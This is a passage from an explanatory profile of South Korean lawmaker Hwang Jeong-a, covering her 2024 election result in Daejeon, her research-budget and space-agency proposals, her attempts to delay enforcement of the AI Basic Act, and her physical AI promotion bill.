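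With Lee, the People Power Party aimed to win more than ten of the 28 seats in the wider Chungcheong region. In 2020 it had won only 8, and none of Daejeon's seven. Shin Yul, a political scientist at Myongji University, thought the party might gain Yuseong-eul because Lee had looked after his constituents well, but doubted the effect would spread across the region, according to Asia Economy's *Sangmin Lee Joins People Power Party... Major Shift in Daejeon Political Scene*.

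### The result

On 10 April 2024 Hwang won 59.26% of the vote and Lee 37.69%. Kim Chan-hoon of New Future, the party Lee Nak-yon had founded, won 3.04%, so the split among the Democrats took few votes from her. Asia Economy's *People Power Party's Crushing Defeat* lists the vote shares in all seven Daejeon constituencies, all of which Democratic candidates won.

| Constituency | Democratic Party (%) | People Power Party (%) | Lead (points) |
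|---|---|---|---|
| Yuseong-eul (Hwang) | 59.26 | 37.69 | 21.6 |
| Yuseong-gap | 56.77 | 40.84 | 15.9 |
| Seo-gu-eul | 54.58 | 42.87 | 11.7 |
| Seo-gu-gap | 52.83 | 41.43 | 11.4 |
| Dong-gu | 53.28 | 45.06 | 8.2 |
| Daedeok-gu | 50.92 | 43.05 | 7.9 |
| Jung-gu | 52.08 | 47.91 | 4.2 |

Hwang won the highest share of the vote of any candidate in the city, almost six points above the average for the other six Democrats. Lee won the lowest share of the seven People Power candidates, despite his 20 years in the Assembly. Either his personal following was too small to make up for his new party's unpopularity, or his change of party had put off many of his old supporters.

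Much of her lead would probably have gone to any Democrat. The best comparison is Yuseong-gap, the other half of the same district, where the party's Jo Seung-rae won a third term by 15.9 points. Hwang's lead was between five and six points larger, a difference that could reflect her candidacy, the research cuts, Lee's change of party and ordinary differences between neighbourhoods. She would still have won easily with Jo's margin. The comparison may be a little unfair to her, because Jo was the incumbent. Anger over the cuts may also have raised his vote, since not all researchers live near their laboratories.

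The Democrats also started from a strong position, having won all seven Daejeon seats in 2020, with Lee himself as their candidate in Yuseong-eul. The swing since then may have been small. In Jung-gu, the closest race in both elections, the Democrats faced Lee Eun-gwon both times. They beat him by 2.2 points in 2020, according to Lim in *'Public Sentiment Barometer' Incheon and Chungcheong Also Show Overwhelming Victory*, and by 4.2 in 2024. One constituency cannot represent a whole city, and the Democrats had changed their candidate there, but that two-point change is far smaller than Hwang's margin.

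Nationally, the Democrats won 175 of the 300 seats and the People Power Party 108. Turnout was 67%, the highest in 32 years. *South Korea's 2024 General Election*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the vote as an implicit referendum on President Yoon. His approval rating had mostly stayed between 35% and 40% since he took office. It rose a little in early 2024, then fell again after he announced in February that medical schools would take up to 2,000 more students a year, a plan that doctors fought so hard that major hospitals were paralysed, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The leaders of the two main parties each spent the campaign asking voters to pass judgement on the other, as the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Ballot* shows from the words they used most in their speeches. Voters in Yuseong-eul had all of this in mind as well as the research budget,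 and the vote shares can't show how much each mattered.

Lee took a similar view of the government's troubles after his defeat. In a May 2024 interview, Asia Economy's *People Power Party Needs Leadership to Overcome Powerlessness*, he said that the public will not accept even a good policy without careful strategy, and that Yoon should think hard about this. His example was the medical schools, though the same criticism fits the research cuts at least as well. He planned to return to the law and find some public role alongside it. He died in October 2025.

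Hwang and Park Jeong-hyun, who won Daedeok-gu for the Democrats, were the first women to win constituency seats in Daejeon. Nationwide, a record 36 women won constituencies, 24 of them Democrats, according to Daum News' *Record number of women lawmakers win constituency seats in general election*. Women still won less than 15% of the constituency seats.

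## What has she done in the National Assembly and in her party?

Hwang became a party spokesperson before her term began. Lee Jae-myung, then the Democratic leader, offered her the job on 19 April 2024, when they appeared together on a YouTube broadcast, and the party confirmed it two days later. She promised to speak for scientists and for young people hurt by the research cuts, according to Asia Economy's *Hwang Jeong-a Elected as Member of the National Assembly, Appointed as Spokesperson*. Because a spokesperson puts the party's case on whatever is in the news, the post gave her a good deal of attention for a newcomer, though science was only part of the job.

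In the first half of the Assembly's four-year term, she sat on the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee. The committee suited her background, but it was a difficult place to get a bill passed because it also handles public broadcasting, which the parties fight over constantly. Lee In-seon of the People Power Party had warned before the term began that these fights could hold up urgent science bills. In November 2025, Asia Economy's *Despite Pledging an "AI Highway," Support Legislation Stalls* reported that this was happening, with 27 AI bills pending in the Assembly, some for nearly a year, while the committee was deadlocked over broadcasting.

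Hwang's party went from opposition to government when Lee Jae-myung became president in 2025. By June 2026 she was secretary of the industry subcommittee in the Democrats' Committee for Building an AI Powerhouse. The Assembly reassigns committee seats halfway through its term, and the Democrats had picked 11 committee chairs by 3 July, according to *"Is This Political Retaliation?" Lee Eon-ju, Left Off Standing Committee Chair List* (Financial News, 2026). It is unclear which committee Hwang has sat on since then. *김민석 "용혜인 논란, 우려·비판 듣고 깊이 생각 중"* (라, 2026) names Kim Min-seok as party leader in September, but it is also unclear whether Hwang has a post under him.

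### Three research bills

Hwang introduced her first three bills as a package as soon as the Assembly opened on 30 May 2024. She called them the National R&D System Reconstruction Acts, and they aimed to put 5% of the national budget into research. She told Asia Economy that she had prepared for this "a hundred times" and would keep going until they passed.

Hwang's 5% target would have done little more than restore the share of the national budget that research had before the 2024 cut. In 2023, research received about 31 trillion won out of 639 trillion, or 4.9%. In 2024, it received 26.5 trillion out of about 657 trillion, or 4%. A 5% share that year would have been about 33 trillion won.

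A binding minimum would have made it harder for a government to take the money away. Yoon would have had to change the law before he could make the 2024 cut. The Democrats also had a practical reason to put the figure into law. Under Article 57 of the constitution, the Assembly can cut the government's spending plans but cannot increase any item without the government's consent. An opposition party with a large majority could therefore block a budget, but it could not vote more money for laboratories on its own.

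One fair objection to a fixed share is that it ties research to the size of the whole budget, so a rise in pensions or emergency aid would oblige the government to fund more research, whether or not good projects were waiting. It also does not address Lee Jong-ho's complaint that the funding system needed reform, or determine who gets the money. Researchers at the Daedeok institutes could still have depended on short projects for their salaries with the share at 5%.

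It is unclear whether any of the three bills has become law. She got much of what she wanted anyway after the change of government. The 2026 budget proposal gave research about 35 trillion won out of 728 trillion, close to its 2023 share. A later government could cut that share as quickly as Yoon did, unless the law prevents it.

### A space research headquarters for Daejeon

The Korea AeroSpace Administration (KASA), the national space agency, opened on 27 May 2024 in Sacheon, a city near the south coast about 160 km from Daejeon. It took charge of two institutes in Daejeon: the Korea Aerospace Research Institute, which develops rockets and satellites, and KASI, Hwang's former employer. Many people in the field worried that an agency so far from the laboratories would weaken research.

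On 9 July Hwang met KASA's head, Yoon Young-bin, and asked him to set up a research and development headquarters in Yuseong, her own district. Asia Economy's *Rep. Hwang Jeonga* reports her argument that, besides the two institutes, Daejeon has KAIST, the Agency for Defense Development, national institutes for electronics and for geology, and many space companies. She added that the world space market would pass $1.5 trillion by 2040 and that countries were already in a war "without gunfire" for supremacy in space. These last two points support spending on space, but they would support a headquarters in Sacheon equally well.

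She also asked for more money and staff for the two institutes, better conditions for their researchers, and reform of the system that makes institutes compete for projects to cover wages. These requests may matter more to the researchers than the location of a headquarters. Yoon Young-bin replied that he would do his best to make the two institutes work as one team and would review her suggestions thoroughly, but he did not commit to a headquarters.

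Hwang then sponsored a bill to create one. She was due to host a forum on the plan at the Assembly on 14 November 2025, and by then she also wanted a proposed agency for promoting the aerospace industry to go to Daejeon. Asia Economy's *Jeongah Hwang* lists all seven of Daejeon's lawmakers among the hosts, with the city government as a partner and KASA as a sponsor. Yang Jun-seok of the Daejeon Research Institute was to give the main talk, on where to put KASA's research functions. Five of the seven panelists came from companies, universities or institutes in Daejeon, and one came from a university in Jeonju. The seventh, a KASA official, was the only speaker representing Sacheon.

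Sacheon does have a case, since Korea Aerospace Industries, the country's main aircraft manufacturer, has its headquarters there, and South Gyeongsang Province has much of the industry that supplies it. KASA's supporters in the province wanted the agency to build a space industry near those factories and bring skilled public jobs to a region that has few. If the research headquarters went to Daejeon, Sacheon could be left with little more than the administrators. Splitting a new agency between two cities could also cause the problem Hwang complains of, with decisions made in one place and the engineers who carry them out in another.

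Both sides can cite the government's own plan, which in 2022 divided the space industry among three regions, with satellites in South Gyeongsang, rockets in South Jeolla, and research and training in Daejeon. A research headquarters in Daejeon would fit that division, but the researchers are already there and do not need a new headquarters to stay. Hwang's argument depends on whether distance is making KASA's research worse, and the general worries of 2024 are weaker evidence of that than something like a list of delayed projects would be. She also had an obvious interest, since the headquarters would be in her district. At the time of the forum, she was still calling for the bill to be passed quickly.

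### The AI Basic Act

On 24 May 2024, the science minister asked a meeting of 11 lawmakers-elect to take an interest in the space agency and a planned law on AI. Hwang replied that the space agency and research budgets were urgent, but did not name AI as a priority, according to Asia Economy's *22nd National Assembly Electees in Science and Technology Field*.

Hwang had a small part in the AI Basic Act, which combines support for the AI industry with duties for companies. The Assembly made the Act by merging 19 bills. The law firm Shin & Kim's note *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists five from Yoon's party, two sponsored jointly by lawmakers from both sides, and 12 from the opposition, including Hwang's.

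A subcommittee of the science committee approved the merged text on 21 November 2024. The text left out a proposed ban on some kinds of AI because companies feared too much regulation, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'*. The full Assembly passed the Act on 26 December. It had overwhelming support from both parties despite the national turmoil over Yoon's declaration of martial law and his impeachment, according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

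Jo In-cheol, a Democrat from Gwangju, deserves more credit for the law than Hwang does. His first bill was on AI, and Asia Economy's *Jo Incheol* credits it with laying the foundation for the merged version. That account is favourable to Jo and may well exaggerate his role, but there is no comparable account of Hwang. She was one of many sponsors, and nothing suggests that she led the work.

After the law passed, she became more prominent for wanting to delay part of it. At a hearing of the science committee on 25 February 2025, Park Seong-ho, head of an association of internet companies, asked for the support measures to start first and for a grace period of two to three years on the regulations. According to Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, he argued that Korea would be the first country to put a full law of this kind into effect and that nobody could yet say exactly which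 systems it covered.

On 17 April, less than four months after the Act passed, Hwang announced a bill to delay Articles 31 to 35 by three years. She said that Korea could miss its "golden opportunity" to become an AI power if it regulated too early, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). These five articles contain most of what the Act requires of companies. Several concern "high-impact" AI, meaning systems in listed fields that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

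| Article | What companies must do |
|---|---|
| 31 | Tell users when a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and label what generative AI produces, including deepfakes |
| 32 | For the largest AI systems, assess and reduce risks, monitor the system and report to the science minister |
| 33 | Check whether a system counts as high-impact |
| 34 | For high-impact AI, manage risks, explain the system, protect users and keep it under human supervision |
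| 35 | Try to assess how high-impact AI affects people's basic rights |

The Act was due to take effect in January 2026, so her bill would have moved all of this to January 2029. Uncertainty about the term "high-impact" was a good reason to delay Articles 33 to 35, but not the labels on deepfakes, since a company can tell whether its own product generated a video. Article 32 uses a computing threshold instead, which a draft decree of September 2025 set at 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Few Korean start-ups were likely to come close to it.

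The bill made little progress. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2025) lists an amendment introduced on 17 April, probably hers, as still under deliberation. MLex's *AI law revision may not proceed quickly* reported that, after the change of government, a lawmaker from the new ruling party thought the Assembly was unlikely to review the delay soon.

Hwang had scaled back her request by the science committee's annual audit on 29 October 2025, when she proposed a grace period of about three years on investigations and fines for start-ups and other young companies. She also wanted companies to have time to correct a mistake before the ministry fined them. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, answered that he was considering a grace period of more than a year for fines, and possibly one for investigations too, according to Asia Economy's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*.

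This was a better proposal than the one in April. It left the duties in place and addressed what small companies feared most, the officials' power to investigate a company on the basis of a complaint. Park had warned in February that a competitor could make a false one. A start-up might survive the Act's largest fine, 30 million won (about $20,000), but a company with ten employees and no lawyer could lose weeks to an investigation.

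Hwang supported her case with an analysis by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. This was probably 김 and 오마르's (2025) report, *통합적 접근의 명암*, published the month before. They praised the Act's measures to build up the industry but argued that its regulations could undo the benefit, since labelling and reporting rules create paperwork without making companies more accountable. They also criticised the Act's rules favouring small and medium-sized companies, arguing that Korea needs large ones to compete abroad. The report supports Hwang's general complaint about the regulations, but it is an odd source to cite in favour of special treatment for start-ups.

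The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with its duties intact, but the government suspended fines for at least a year. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) describes the suspension as a response to calls for delay from businesses and at least one lawmaker, who had proposed January 2029. Hwang's bill proposed that date, so she can probably claim some credit for the suspension, although she had asked for three years rather than one.

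In a December 2025 survey that Lee cites, 98% of 101 AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply, which supports Hwang's position. But the suspension also has critics. Civil society groups told the government that the Act already did too little to protect people, and without fines a company loses nothing by ignoring it. Lee recommends phasing in enforcement and raising the fines, because 30 million won means little to a large company. Hwang's reported remarks on the Act are almost all about how regulation could harm Korean industry, and she has said much less in public about how AI could harm its users.

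### The physical AI bill

Hwang's largest piece of AI legislation is a special bill to promote physical AI, which is AI that acts in the world through robots, vehicles or factory equipment. She announced it on 5 June 2026, the day Jensen Huang, head of the American chip company Nvidia, came to Korea looking for partners in the field. Asia Economy's *'Special Act on Physical AI' Proposed Ahead of Jensen Huang's Visit* (2026) sets out the main provisions.

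Her most important bill would change Korea's "regulatory sandbox", which lets a company test a product under a temporary exemption from rules that would otherwise forbid it. Companies now apply to different ministries depending on the product, but they would all apply to the science ministry instead. A company would get its exemption automatically if the ministry sent no refusal within 60 days. Exemptions would last five years instead of two. The bill would also create pilot areas for testing robots and self-driving vehicles under looser rules.

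A delivery robot films everyone it passes, and privacy law limits what its maker can do with the footage. Hwang's bill would also let companies use original data, meaning unaltered recordings, to run robots and train AI. In return, they would have to manage personal data more strictly and destroy it five years after collecting it.

Most of the remaining measures would help the industry. The government would offer incentives to attract foreign experts, build shared infrastructure for bringing AI into factories, and supply free training data. For safety, the bill would create a system for certifying performance and require insurance. A committee under the prime minister would settle disputes between ministries.

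Hwang argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The AI Basic Act has only general rules, while separate laws cover robots and self-driving cars, and none of them fits a product whose software and hardware work as one. Asia Economy's *Special Act on Physical AI Introduced to Coincide with Jensen Huang's Visit* reported her saying that the bill came from the "vivid voices" of leading Korean companies. SK Group, Hyundai Motor and Kakao Mobility had joined a forum her subcommittee held in April, where companies complained about barriers to testing and selling their products. These companies are much bigger than the start-ups she had spoken for the previous October.

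A company can run out of money while it waits for a permit, so a deadline is reasonable. Automatic approval is riskier. An official who hasn't finished checking a robot by the 59th day can refuse it to be safe, which defeats the purpose, or let it through before the check is finished. The bill would also put the ministry whose job is to promote AI in charge of the applications. Compulsory insurance helps people only after a robot has injured them.

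The data rules raise a similar problem. Someone who walks past a robot has not agreed to be recorded for its training, and five years is a long time to keep a recording of a stranger's face. But blurring faces can remove what a robot needs to learn, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. Whether the exchange is fair depends on how strict the new controls are and who checks them.

The bill competes with another from Hwang's own party. In September 2026 Han Byung-do, the Democrats' floor leader, introduced a bill covering everything from testing to safety for mobile robots with uses such as delivery, security and parking, according to 윤 (2026), in *한병도, '로봇특별법' 발의…이동로봇 상용화·안전관리 통합 지원*. Some products could fall under both bills.

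On 22 October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, made a special act on physical AI its first request for AI legislation and urged the Assembly to pass one by the end of the year, as 류 (2026) reported in *경제계 "피지컬 AI 지원법 연내 통과 시급"…내년 AI 정책과제 11건 건의*. No such act had passed by then. A month later, in *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데…안전·책임 기준 '제각각'*, 이 (2026) reported a warning that the robot bills were moving fast while each ministry regulated in its own way. Hwang's committee under the prime minister could help with that. The same report called for clearer rules on who is responsible for robot accidents. Compulsory insurance settles only part of that, because insurers still need to know whether the owner, the manufacturer or the developer of the AI was at fault.
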